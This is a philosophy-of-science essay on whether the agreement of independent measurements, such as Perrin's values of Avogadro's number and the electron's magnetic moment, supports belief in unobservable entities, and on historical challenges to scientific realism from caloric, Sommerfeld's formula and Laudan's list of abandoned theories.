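Perrin thought the most likely value of Avogadro's number was 7.05 × 10²³, which is 17% too high. His later book *Atoms* (Perrin, 1916) lists thirteen values between 6.0 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. He concluded that their agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty".

The methods were less independent than their number suggests. All three radium values rely on the same count, by Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger, of the alpha particles that a gram of radium gives off each second. If that count was 5% too low, so was each value. The calculation from the decay of radium also used a half-life of 2,000 years. The correct figure is about 1,600, which would have lowered the result from 7.05 to about 5.6, so its exact agreement with Perrin's preferred value was partly luck. Better measurements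 of helium later lowered another of the three values from 7.1 to 6.2.

Perrin's own methods also shared some assumptions. The counts at different heights and the displacements both required the radius of the grains. But a radius 5% too small would have made N about 17% too high when calculated from the counts and only 5% too high when calculated from the displacements, so a serious mistake about the radius should have made the two values disagree.

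Perrin may also have been influenced by what he expected to find. If he had given more weight to the series with more measurements, the displacements would have given 6.87 instead of 7.0. He had a reason for using the plain average, since small errors in marking the grains' positions matter more over short times, but he already knew which answer would match his earlier one. He pointed out that another physicist, Moulin, had calculated the helium value only after Perrin published his own results. That rules out any influence from Moulin's calculation on Perrin, but Perrin's results could still have influenced Moulin.

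These are good reasons not to give much weight to agreement to within 1%, but they do not explain the rough agreement across the table. No single mistake would affect measurements based on the blue of the sky, on the radiation from a furnace and on the flashes that alpha particles make on a screen. The wide ranges from the less precise methods overlap the narrower ones, and they all suggest the same order of magnitude.

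### What the agreement was evidence for

Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that molecules were the common cause of Perrin's results. If two wedding guests fall ill on the same night, we suspect something they both ate, because separate illnesses would be a coincidence. It would be a much greater coincidence if there were no molecules and so many experiments still gave similar values for N. Klodian Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, calls this "the blunt rationale" and complains that philosophers who rely on it say little about what the agreement contributed to Perrin's case.

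The wedding analogy is also imperfect. The guests ate the same food, but the water molecules that pushed Perrin's grains were unrelated to the helium from Rutherford's radium. The fact that a mole of any substance contains the same number of particles connects the experiments and can explain why their results agree, but it is not a cause in the ordinary sense.

Peter Achinstein treats Perrin's result as evidence for the hypothesis that substances consist of molecules and that N is about 6 × 10²³. He argues that earlier evidence had already made the existence of molecules at least as likely as not. Perrin's result was more likely if the hypothesis was true than if it was false, so it raised the probability further. Van Fraassen finds it surprising that Achinstein assumes so much and concludes only that the probability went up. His criticism is fair if the argument is meant to persuade sceptics,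 since someone who thought molecules unlikely would reject its starting point.

Stathis Psillos also thinks that Perrin confirmed a specific hypothesis, but by inference to the best explanation. He thinks Perrin could argue this way only because he already accepted the general practice of explaining visible things by invisible ones. Chen and Hricko, in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, reply that Perrin's case needs no general defence of this practice. They think that finding the number of particles in a given amount of a substance is itself a good reason to believe in the particles. But they think it supports belief only in separate, unobservable particles, and they deny that Perrin confirmed the kinetic theory, since he used that theory to calculate the number.

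Demopoulos (2017), in *On Theories*, explains the change of opinion by what he calls theory-mediated measurement, in which scientists use a theory to calculate a property of something inaccessible from things they can measure. The kinetic theory had explained the behaviour of gases for decades without convincing everyone. After Perrin, scientists could find the properties of molecules in several independent ways. Demopoulos thinks this is why Poincaré, who had always distrusted arguments from successful explanation, accepted molecules in 1912. Poincaré pointed out that the brightness of the sky depends on how many molecules a gram of matter contains. Ivanova (2013), in *Did Perrin's Experiments Convert Poincare to Scientific Realism?*, argues that Poincaré accepted atoms without becoming a scientific realist.

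Demopoulos's account explains the timing well, but I doubt it avoids the inference Salmon had in mind. A calculation of N is a measurement of molecules only if molecules exist. The agreement is a reason to think they do because it would be unlikely if they didn't, which is the argument from coincidence again.

Smith and Seth also describe Perrin's work as theory-mediated measurement, but they are more cautious about what it established. In the chapter *Implications for Molecular-Kinetic Theory* (2020), they consider what his findings show if we don't assume that the grains have the same average energy as the molecules around them. Perrin's counts and displacements then give the average energy of a grain, but not the number of molecules. In *Realism, physical meaningfulness, and molecular spectroscopy* (2023), Miyake and Smith argue that philosophers should look instead at the period after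 the late 1920s, when stable measurements of molecules first became possible.

The radium results are important here because they involve no grains. Rutherford counted the flashes that alpha particles made on a screen and checked his count against the jerks of an electrometer needle. Alpha particles turn into ordinary helium, so physicists can calculate the number of atoms in a mole by comparing the count with the volume of helium that radium produces. If N were only a constant in the laws for jiggling grains, its agreement with the value calculated from counting flashes would be surprising. The agreement therefore supports both the assumption about energy and the claim that N is a count of real objects.

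### Van Fraassen's reading of Perrin

Van Fraassen accepts that Perrin achieved something important but denies that he proved molecules real. Drawing on the mathematician Hermann Weyl, he holds that scientists want every significant quantity in a theory to meet two conditions. They must be able to work out its value from measurements, using the theory if necessary, and different ways of doing so must give the same value. Perrin finally showed that the quantities in the kinetic theory met these conditions. The agreement was a success because the results were "up to nature" and could have conflicted. But van Fraassen thinks it showed only that physicists were right to keep developing atomic theories instead of rival ones.

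He points out that Perrin assumed that matter consists of particles and did not set out to test this. Perrin also used models in which molecules are hard, elastic spheres, although other physicists were already finding that atoms have parts. This is a good objection to the view that Perrin proved the kinetic theory true, but it is weaker against Chen and Hricko's claim that there are separate particles of some kind.

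Perrin himself showed how to express his results without mentioning molecules. If one law gives N in terms of the light from a furnace, and another gives it in terms of the movement of grains, setting the two expressions equal eliminates N and leaves a law that connects the furnace with the grains. Perrin noted that a physicist who measures the yellow light from molten iron can use this law to correct a colleague's observations of grains in water. Thirteen equations for N yield twelve laws of this kind.

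A constructive empiricist could believe all twelve laws and suspend judgement about molecules. But Perrin warned that removing molecules from laws that nobody could have found without the idea of them would be like cutting the roots of a plant. The idea's role in finding the laws does not prove that molecules exist, since a false idea can lead to a true law. But someone who believes the twelve laws expects furnaces, radium and grains to keep behaving as if there were about 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole, and the evidence for this expectation is the same evidence that supports molecules. Van Fraassen says it would be strange to read Perrin's results as evidence that molecules exist, but he does not show that this evidence is weak.

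### The same dots under two microscopes

Ian Hacking used agreement between different kinds of microscope to argue for belief in things seen through them. Platelets are small cell fragments that help blood to clot. Under an electron microscope, dark dots appear inside them, which biologists call dense bodies because they let few electrons through. To find out whether the microscope was producing the dots, biologists put platelets on a fine metal grid with lettered squares, photographed them with an electron microscope, and then looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that a specimen gives off. They saw the same arrangement of dots. Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two such different physical processes kept producing identical patterns and there was nothing there.

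A sceptic can object that the agreement is less surprising than it looks, because the people who build microscopes make them agree. They try a new microscope on familiar specimens, adjust it until its images match those from older microscopes, and discard designs that never match. They may also learn to ignore features that appear in only one kind of image.

This objection holds for the specimens used for calibration but not for new ones. Two astronomers can adjust their telescopes until both give a sharp image of the moon, but this won't make them see the same number of moons around Jupiter. Similarly, biologists could adjust both microscopes to show the letters on the grid, but this would not determine where the dots appeared in a platelet that nobody had examined before.

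A more serious danger is that both microscopes may show damage caused by preparing the specimen. Biologists once thought bacteria contained small folded pouches called mesosomes, because they saw them in many electron microscope images. They later concluded that the chemicals used to preserve the bacteria had produced the pouches. Two kinds of microscope might have agreed about mesosomes if biologists had used the same chemicals for both. Agreement between microscopes is good evidence that neither one created the dots, but biologists also need to vary the preparation and do further tests to find out what the dots are.

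### The magnetism of a single electron

Physicists have made a far more exact comparison using the electron itself. An electron behaves like a tiny magnet, and they express its strength as a number, g/2, in a unit based on the electron's charge and mass. Paul Dirac's theory of 1928 implies that g/2 is exactly 1. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged matter, adds a small correction:

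g/2 = 1 + α/2π − 0.328(α/π)² + 1.181(α/π)³ − …

Here α is the fine-structure constant, which measures how strongly charged particles interact with light. It depends on the electron's charge and is about 1/137. The first correction is 0.0011614097, the second is −0.0000017723, and the third is 0.0000000148. Adding them to 1 gives a g/2 of about 1.0011596522. Physicists have calculated two further terms and added the small effects of other particles.

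To measure g/2, they hold one electron in a trap with a strong magnetic field and cool it to its lowest quantum states. The field makes the electron circle at a frequency of eB/2πm, where B is the strength of the field, and makes the direction of its magnetism rotate at g/2 times this frequency. In a field of 5 teslas, the electron circles about 140 billion times a second, and the two frequencies differ by about 162 million. If f is the first frequency and d the difference, then

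g/2 = 1 + d/f.

The strength of the field cancels out, so physicists do not need to know it separately. According to *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (2022), which appeared in a journal in 2023, the result is

g/2 = 1.00115965218059,

with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits, or 0.13 parts in a trillion. An equally precise measurement of the distance to the moon would be right to about a twentieth of a millimetre. The team also got consistent results with fields of different strengths, which *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025) describes as a significant gain in reliability.

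To test quantum electrodynamics with this number, physicists need an independent value of α. The most precise ones come from the recoil of atoms. When an atom absorbs light, it recoils, and the lighter the atom, the faster it moves. A rubidium atom that absorbs one particle of infrared light recoils at about 6 millimetres per second. In the rubidium experiment, lasers give each atom about 500 double kicks, and the experimenters use the interference of atomic waves to measure the change in speed (*Planckian bound on IR/UV mixing from cold-atom interferometry*, 2025).

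The speed depends on h/M, where h is Planck's constant and M is the mass of the atom. Let m be the mass of the electron, c the speed of light, and R∞ the Rydberg constant, which physicists know very accurately from the light of hydrogen atoms. Then

α² = (2R∞/c)(M/m)(h/M).

This method does not use the formula for the electron's magnetism. It isn't completely independent, because physicists also use quantum electrodynamics to find the Rydberg constant, but any likely error there is much too small to affect the comparison.

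### When the most precise results disagree

If we use quantum electrodynamics to calculate α from the electron's magnetism, we can compare it directly with the values from recoiling atoms:

| Method | 1/α | Uncertainty in the last two digits |
|---|---|---|
| Recoil of caesium atoms, 2018 | 137.035999046 | 27 |
| Magnetism of the electron, 2023 | 137.035999166 | 15 |
| Recoil of rubidium atoms, 2020 | 137.035999206 | 11 |

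The three values agree in their first nine digits, although one comes from a single trapped electron and the other two from atoms that recoil from light. This agreement is strong evidence that the theory connecting them is at least very nearly right about how electrons interact with light.

But the caesium and rubidium values differ by 160 in the last digits. Their combined uncertainty is √(27² + 11²), or about 29, so the difference is about 5.5 standard deviations. If both groups have estimated their uncertainties correctly, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 25 million comparisons. *Probing a Light Scalar Boson with a few-MeV Proton Beam Deep Underground* (2025) reports that the electron's measured magnetism is about four standard deviations weaker than the prediction from the caesium value, and about two standard deviations stronger than the prediction from the rubidium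 value.

A new particle might change the electron's magnetism slightly, but that alone would not explain why two kinds of atom give different values of α. *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2025) attributes this discrepancy to the measurements of α rather than to the theory. For now, prediction and measurement agree to about 0.7 parts in a trillion, and resolving the discrepancy in α could make the test ten times stricter. In January 2026, *Compatibility of the Updated $(g-2)_\mu$, $(g-2)_e$ and PADME-Favored Couplings* still treated the two values of α as separate scenarios.

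The disagreement is evidence about whether scientists force their measurements to agree. The rubidium group knew the caesium result and had a reason to want to match it, since a conflict suggests that somebody has made a mistake. If physicists could simply adjust their instruments and corrections until they got the accepted answer, the group would probably have done so. Instead, they published the conflict and have been unable to explain it for six years. This shows that careful experimenters cannot always get the agreement they want, although some may still adjust a result towards the expected value, as Perrin may have done slightly.

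It also shows that agreement is only as informative as the measurements are precise. *New Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment and the Fine Structure Constant* (2008), an earlier paper by the same team, reported that the value of α derived from its measurement of the electron's magnetism was 20 times as precise as any independent value, so comparing them could not have revealed a conflict in the tenth digit. Likewise, Perrin's methods could agree about N partly because most of them were too rough to reveal a difference of 10%.

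Physicists hope that measuring α with different atoms will reveal the source of the conflict. The *Technical Proposal for the Atom Interferometer CERN Experiment (AICE) Facility* (August 2026) describes plans to use strontium and ytterbium, with a different kind of transition between energy levels. If a new result matched either the rubidium or the caesium value, that would suggest an unnoticed error in the other experiment. If it matched neither, physicists would have to ask whether all the recoil experiments depend on an assumption nobody has questioned.

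## What successful theories later judged false show

Physicists have been confidently wrong about unobservable things before. Maxwell once remarked that the aether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy, but physicists gave it up within a few decades of his death. Laudan (1981) cites the remark in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, which became the best-known attempt to use the history of science against realism.

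### Two arguments from one list

Laudan listed twelve once-successful theories whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, refer to nothing. They include theories of the crystal spheres that were supposed to carry the planets, the four humours of ancient medicine, phlogiston, caloric (a fluid that chemists identified with heat), the vital forces of early physiology, and two kinds of aether. In his view, a theory about something that doesn't exist cannot be even approximately true, however well it predicts. He guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms do refer, there were half a dozen whose terms do not.

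Philosophers have drawn two arguments from this list. The pessimistic induction is a forecast: most successful theories of the past were false, so most of ours probably are too. If Laudan's guess were right and held for current theories, only about one in seven would be about things that exist. But he did not draw his examples at random. He chose them because they had failed, and a list of bankrupt companies does not tell anyone what share of companies go bankrupt. (Some philosophers add that the induction commits the base-rate fallacy, as Howson said of the miracle argument.)

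The other argument uses the list as a source of counterexamples rather than as a basis for forecasts. Realists treat success as a sign of truth, but each theory on the list succeeded without being true. Even a few good counterexamples are a problem for the claim that only truth can explain success. They are a smaller problem for the claim that success is good evidence of truth, because a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off when toast burns is still evidence of fire. The strength of the evidence depends on how often false theories succeed, a figure that Dawid and Hartmann's calculation also depends on.

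Laudan also argued that a theory can be about real things and still be unsuccessful or false. Eighteenth-century theories of chemical atoms were about real things, but they did so badly that most chemists dropped them. Geologists before the 1960s were studying real continents and explained a great deal, but they wrongly denied that continents move sideways.

### Which of the twelve predicted anything new

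Most realists now count a theory as successful only if it has made novel predictions. Vickers, in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, says that most of Laudan's examples then become irrelevant. He gives a list of his own, with twenty cases of novel success, and five of Laudan's twelve have some claim to a place on it:

| Theory | Novel prediction |
|---|---|
| Optical aether | A bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow |
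| Electromagnetic aether | An electron's mass increases with its speed |
| Caloric | The speed of sound in air |
| Phlogiston | Heating a calx (a powdered, burnt metal) in hydrogen turns it back into metal |
| Vital forces | Human embryos have gill slits at one stage |

The other seven are the crystal spheres, the humours, an early theory of static electricity, the geology of Noah's flood, the theory that heat is a vibration, circular inertia and spontaneous generation. Realists usually set these aside.

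But novelty alone is too low a standard. In 1950 Immanuel Velikovsky predicted that the surface of Venus would be hot, because he believed Jupiter had ejected the planet as a comet a few thousand years ago. Most astronomers expected it to be cold, but he was right. Vickers replies that "hot" was so vague that anything above about 50°C would have counted. A numerical prediction can be lucky too. According to the Titius–Bode law of the 1760s, the planets' distances from the sun follow the rule 4 + 3 × 2ⁿ, with the earth's distance set at 10. The rule gives 196 for the next planet beyond Saturn, and Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, is at 192. But it gives 388 for Neptune, which is at 301.

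### Keeping only the parts that did the work

Raising the standard leaves realists with fewer but harder cases. Philip Kitcher in 1993 and Stathis Psillos in 1999 answered these by dividing each theory into parts. Kitcher distinguished working posits, which scientists need to derive the theory's successful predictions, from idle ones. A realist has to believe only the working posits, so a false theory doesn't count against realism if its false parts were idle. Psillos held that realists need only show that the laws and mechanisms behind a past theory's successes survive in present science.

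Critics reply that if realists call a part of a theory "working" because it survived, they are bound to find that the working parts survived. Realists need a way to identify the working parts without relying on what happened later. Otherwise they cannot use the method to decide which parts of present theories to believe.

### Caloric and the speed of sound

Sound travels through air as a series of compressions. Newton calculated its speed as √(P/ρ), where P is the air's pressure and ρ its density. At 6°C this gives about 282 metres per second, but members of the French Academy measured 337 in 1738.

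Newton had in effect assumed that the air stays at one temperature. In *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* (1816), Laplace pointed out that compression warms air and that a sound wave passes too quickly for the heat to escape. The warmer air resists compression more, so sound travels faster. Laplace explained the warming by caloric. He thought that when heated air expands, some of its caloric becomes latent and stops affecting the thermometer, and that compressing the air releases this caloric again.

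His correction multiplies Newton's speed by √γ, where γ is the ratio of the heat needed to warm a gas at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. This ratio later troubled Maxwell. To see why it appears here, suppose a wave compresses some air by a small fraction x, with no heat entering or leaving. We can reach the same state in two steps. First we cool the air at constant pressure until it has shrunk by x, which lowers its absolute temperature T by xT. Then we hold the volume fixed and put back the heat we took out. Warming air at constant volume takes only 1/γ as much heat, so the temperature rises by γxT and the pressure rises by a fraction γx. If the temperature had stayed constant during the compression, the pressure would have risen by only x. The air is therefore γ times as stiff as Newton assumed, and sound travels √γ times as fast.

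Laplace used measurements by two other physicists to put γ at 1.5, and got a speed of sound of about 345 metres per second. Today's value of 1.40 gives 334, which is even closer to the Academy's figure.

Psillos argues that Laplace's derivation did not need caloric, and the derivation supports him. It requires that air which has gained no heat overall ends up in the same state by either route. Laplace could say that the air contained the same amount of caloric, while a physicist today would say that it has almost the same energy, which is true if the compression is small. Someone who thought heat was a motion of particles could have made the same prediction.

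Chang (2002) disagrees in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*. He argues that beliefs about the properties of a material caloric were central to the theory's successes, and that even when part of a theory survives, its survival does not show that it is true. The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell had also observed that Laplace's hypothesis about gases depended entirely on heat being material. Chang and Whewell may well be right about how Laplace thought. But which beliefs the measured speed of sound supported depends more on what the prediction required than on what Laplace had in mind.

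There is also some evidence that people could have separated the parts at the time. In 1783 Lavoisier and Laplace described two views of heat, as a fluid and as a motion, and declined to choose between them. The significance of such caution is disputed. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that we can resolve the dispute by judging how well each side reconstructs what Lavoisier and the chemist Joseph Black said about whether heat is material.

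### Sommerfeld's formula

A formula for the light of hydrogen is a much harder case for the selective reply. In Niels Bohr's model of 1913, an atom's electron circles the nucleus in one of several permitted orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the atom gives off light when the electron drops to a lower one. But some of the lines in hydrogen's spectrum are actually several lines very close together, which physicists call fine structure. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld explained it by allowing elliptical orbits and applying the theory of relativity. An electron in a narrow ellipse speeds up near the nucleus, and its mass increases. As a result, the ellipse slowly turns, so the electron traces a rosette, and its energy changes slightly.

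Leaving out much smaller terms, Sommerfeld's formula for the energy in electronvolts is

E = −13.6 (Z²/n²)[1 + (α²Z²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)].

Z is the charge of the nucleus, which is 1 for hydrogen, and α is the fine-structure constant from the formula for the electron's magnetism. The whole number k runs from 1 to n and fixes the shape of the ellipse. When n is 2, k can be 1 or 2, and the two energies differ by about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts, or one part in 75,000. A helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons has Z = 2, which makes the splitting 16 times as wide. Friedrich Paschen measured the lines of such atoms, and most physicists thought his results settled the matter.

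In 1928 Paul Dirac derived exactly the same formula from a relativistic quantum theory. In his theory, electrons have spin and do not follow orbits. Physicists now regard spin, which nobody had proposed in 1916, as the cause of the fine structure. The physicist Ralph Kronig called the match "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics" (quoted in Vickers 2018, *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*).

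The success was slightly less perfect than this suggests. To predict the lines, physicists also needed a rule for which drops between orbits happen. Between 1916 and 1926, they considered six versions of the theory with different rules, and each was wrong somewhere. Vickers does not think realists can use this as an excuse, because physicists at the time knew of the problems and still considered the theory of hydrogen well confirmed.

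Many physicists think Sommerfeld made two mistakes that cancelled: he left out the electron's wave nature and its spin. He required the electron's angular momentum, in suitable units, to be a whole number. Treating the electron as a wave adds ½ to this number, and spin adds or subtracts another ½, so the result is a whole number again. In 2003 Stefan Keppeler worked this out in detail, using a method halfway between classical and quantum physics. Including the wave correction without spin gives the wrong formula.

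Vickers once called a realist explanation of this success "almost certainly impossible", in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, but he now thinks Sommerfeld's theory had enough of the right structure to explain it. Dirac got spin by making quantum mechanics relativistic, without assuming it separately, just as Sommerfeld got the turning ellipse by making Bohr's model relativistic. Lawrence Biedenharn showed in 1983 that the two calculations correspond closely. Sommerfeld simplified his by viewing the atom from a rotating frame, in which the ellipse stays still, and a matching step in Dirac's calculation makes the spin disappear. Vickers objects to Keppeler's method because it treats spin as a separate ingredient, which Dirac's theory doesn't allow.

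This makes the match less mysterious, but it would not have helped a realist in 1916, because the theory that Sommerfeld's corresponds to did not exist yet and his own derivation used orbits throughout. Vickers accepts that the success should have raised people's confidence even in the orbits, though less than in the mathematical structure. He offers this as advice about what the evidence warrants, not as a description of what physicists of the time could easily have believed, and he says that we have since learned not to expect atoms to resemble visible things. That seems good advice for us, but we learned it from the failure of theories like Sommerfeld's, so the charge of hindsight largely stands in this case.

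### When two mistakes cancel

Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, compares Sommerfeld's formula with a simpler case in which the cancellation is easy to follow. Good conductors of electricity also conduct heat well. In the nineteenth century, physicists found that if we divide a metal's thermal conductivity by its electrical conductivity and by the absolute temperature, we get nearly the same number L for every metal, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. In 1900 Paul Drude explained this by supposing that a metal contains a gas of electrons that fly about and collide with fixed ions. On his theory

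L = mv²c/(3ne²T),

where m, −e and v are an electron's mass, charge and typical speed, n is the number of electrons per unit volume, and c is the heat it takes to warm them by one degree. Treating the electrons as an ordinary gas gives L = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

Electrons in metals are not an ordinary gas. According to the quantum theory Sommerfeld developed in 1928, Drude's value for the electrons' squared speed, v², was about 100 times too small at room temperature, and his value for their heat capacity, c, was about 100 times too large. The errors nearly cancelled because L depends on the product of the two. If Drude had used the right speed with the wrong heat capacity, his prediction would have been about 100 times too large. Correcting one part of a false theory can therefore make its predictions worse.

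Pizzochero concludes that coincidence is sometimes the right explanation of a theory's success. Drude's case shows this, but it is a weaker example than Sommerfeld's. Drude's theory gives less than half the measured value, and his own result was closer only because a mistake in his calculation doubled it. Part of his success was also not a coincidence, because he assumed that the same electrons carry both the charge and the heat, which is roughly true. This is why the number of electrons and the time between their collisions, which vary from metal to metal, drop out of L.

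### Theories nobody had thought of

Sommerfeld never considered spin because no one had thought of it yet. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argued that this is normal in science. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when one they had not thought of fitted their evidence just as well. Van Fraassen had warned that scientists might be choosing from a bad lot, and Stanford offered historical evidence that they usually have been.

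One of his main examples is heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the offspring. Darwin took it for granted that a parent's body must somehow cause the child's. He did not consider that parent and child might be alike because both grow from the same line of hereditary material. His cousin Francis Galton suggested a similar idea within a few years.

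Some realists reply that Stanford's examples are mostly about individuals. Darwin missed the alternative but Galton found it, and today thousands of people look for weaknesses in any important theory. Stanford answered in 2015 that modern science may be worse at producing radical alternatives, because researchers depend on grants and the approval of their peers. Both claims are plausible but hard to measure.

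Other realists point out that evidence has improved in quality as well as quantity. If Darwin's methods were much weaker than ours, his failure is weak evidence of how often we fail. This reply is fair where the improvement bears on the claim in question. Biologists can now read DNA directly, so an unknown rival to the claim that DNA carries genes would have to explain an enormous amount of evidence. Better instruments have done less to settle what a wave function is, and physicists already have several rival theories that fit the evidence.

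### How recent most science is

Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that Laudan's examples come from the wrong period. The amount of scientific work, measured by published papers or by the number of scientists, has doubled roughly every 20 years. If that has always been so, the share of all scientific work that is more than t years old is

2^(−t/20).

For t = 100 this is 1/32, or about 3%. Fahrbach estimated that at least 95% of all scientific work had been done since 1915. Nearly all of Laudan's theories date from before then. Fahrbach maintained that the best theories, such as the theory of evolution and the periodic table of the elements, have been stable since then.

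K. Brad Wray objected that scientists could have made Fahrbach's argument at any time, because most science is always recent as long as science keeps doubling. A physicist in 1890 could have pointed out that three quarters of all physics had been done in the previous 40 years, and that the wave theory of light and its aether had been secure throughout. Fahrbach answers that today's best theories have passed far more tests, and more demanding ones, than any theory had by 1890.

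That answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on the evidence for particular theories rather than on the growth of science. Many papers can share one mistaken assumption. Laudan's geologists are also a difficult case for Fahrbach, since they denied that continents move until the 1960s, well inside the stable period. He can say that their theory was never among the best supported, but then he needs a way to tell which theories are.

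Vickers proposed a test in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). He thinks that a claim will last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists are willing to call it an established fact and they form a large, international and diverse community. The test applies to single claims, not whole theories, so "there are electrons" could pass even if an account of what electrons are does not. It probably excludes the old geological view that continents do not move, because continental drift had serious defenders outside the United States, such as Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain. Anyone can apply the test without hindsight by surveying scientists now. Its weakness is that communities of this size are fairly new, so there has been little time for the claims they firmly agree on to be overturned. Agreement is also at best a sign that the evidence is good, since scientists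 who have all overlooked the same alternative will still agree.

### Things that scientists inferred before they saw them

A more direct check is to look at things that scientists inferred from instruments and people later saw. In December 1898 Marie and Pierre Curie and their colleague Gustave Bémont announced that the ore pitchblende contained a new element, radium. Nobody could see or weigh it, but one extract from the ore was far more radioactive than uranium, and its spectrum had a line that matched no known element and grew stronger as they purified the extract. By 1902, after processing tonnes of ore residue, Marie Curie had about a tenth of a gram of radium chloride. In 1910 she and André Debierne produced the metal itself.

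Such inferences have also failed. In 1869 astronomers saw a green line in the light of the sun's outer atmosphere, which they later attributed to an unknown element, "coronium". About 70 years after the line was first seen, physicists traced it to iron atoms that had lost 13 electrons. Helium, which astronomers had also inferred from a line in sunlight, was found on earth in 1895. Unlike the Curies, who had two kinds of evidence from the start, the astronomers who proposed coronium had only spectra.

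Van Fraassen could accept all this. By his definition radium was always observable, because a large enough piece is visible, so the Curies never inferred anything unobservable. But their evidence in 1898 consisted of instrument readings and theory, like the evidence for electrons, and they could not have known from the readings alone whether they would ever have enough radium to see. Their success therefore gives some support to the same kind of reasoning about things nobody can see, although one case, or three, is a small sample, and very small things may be less like what we know.

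### Whether electrons could go the way of caloric

Physicists have abandoned a long series of false theories about the electron, including Larmor's twist in the aether, Bohr's circular orbits, Sommerfeld's rosette-shaped orbits and Drude's electron gas. A pessimist can add them to Laudan's list of successful theories later judged false. But each was a theory of what electrons are or how they move, and physicists who gave one up still needed something with the charge and mass they had measured.

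Caloric had less support of this kind, although chemists could measure quantities of heat in several ways that agreed. Those measurements supported the quantity, which physics still uses but now understands as a transfer of energy. They gave no evidence that heat came in countable pieces, and in 1798 Count Rumford found that he could produce it without apparent limit by boring a cannon. Electric charge does come in countable pieces, and the Stanford physicists could add electrons to a niobium ball one at a time. The aether had even less support than caloric, since attempts to measure the earth's motion through it found nothing.

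Whether scientists say that a thing never existed also depends partly on whether they keep its name. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, points out that dropping a word can hide how much of a theory has survived, and that keeping one can hide a radical change. He asks what we might now be saying if physicists had kept "caloric" and "ether". They did keep "electron", and if they one day decide that electrons are patterns in something deeper, they may keep the word again or coin a new one. Either way, the new theory will have to include something that carries the electron's charge, is deflected by the fields Thomson used and can be trapped one at a time for measurement.

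So the historical record is a much stronger reason to doubt that electrons are lasting individuals, or that they follow definite paths, than to doubt that they exist. But to Maxwell and his contemporaries, the claim that light waves must be waves in something seemed to add nothing to what they had established, and the claim was false. A claim about electrons that now looks just as modest may also contain an assumption nobody has noticed.
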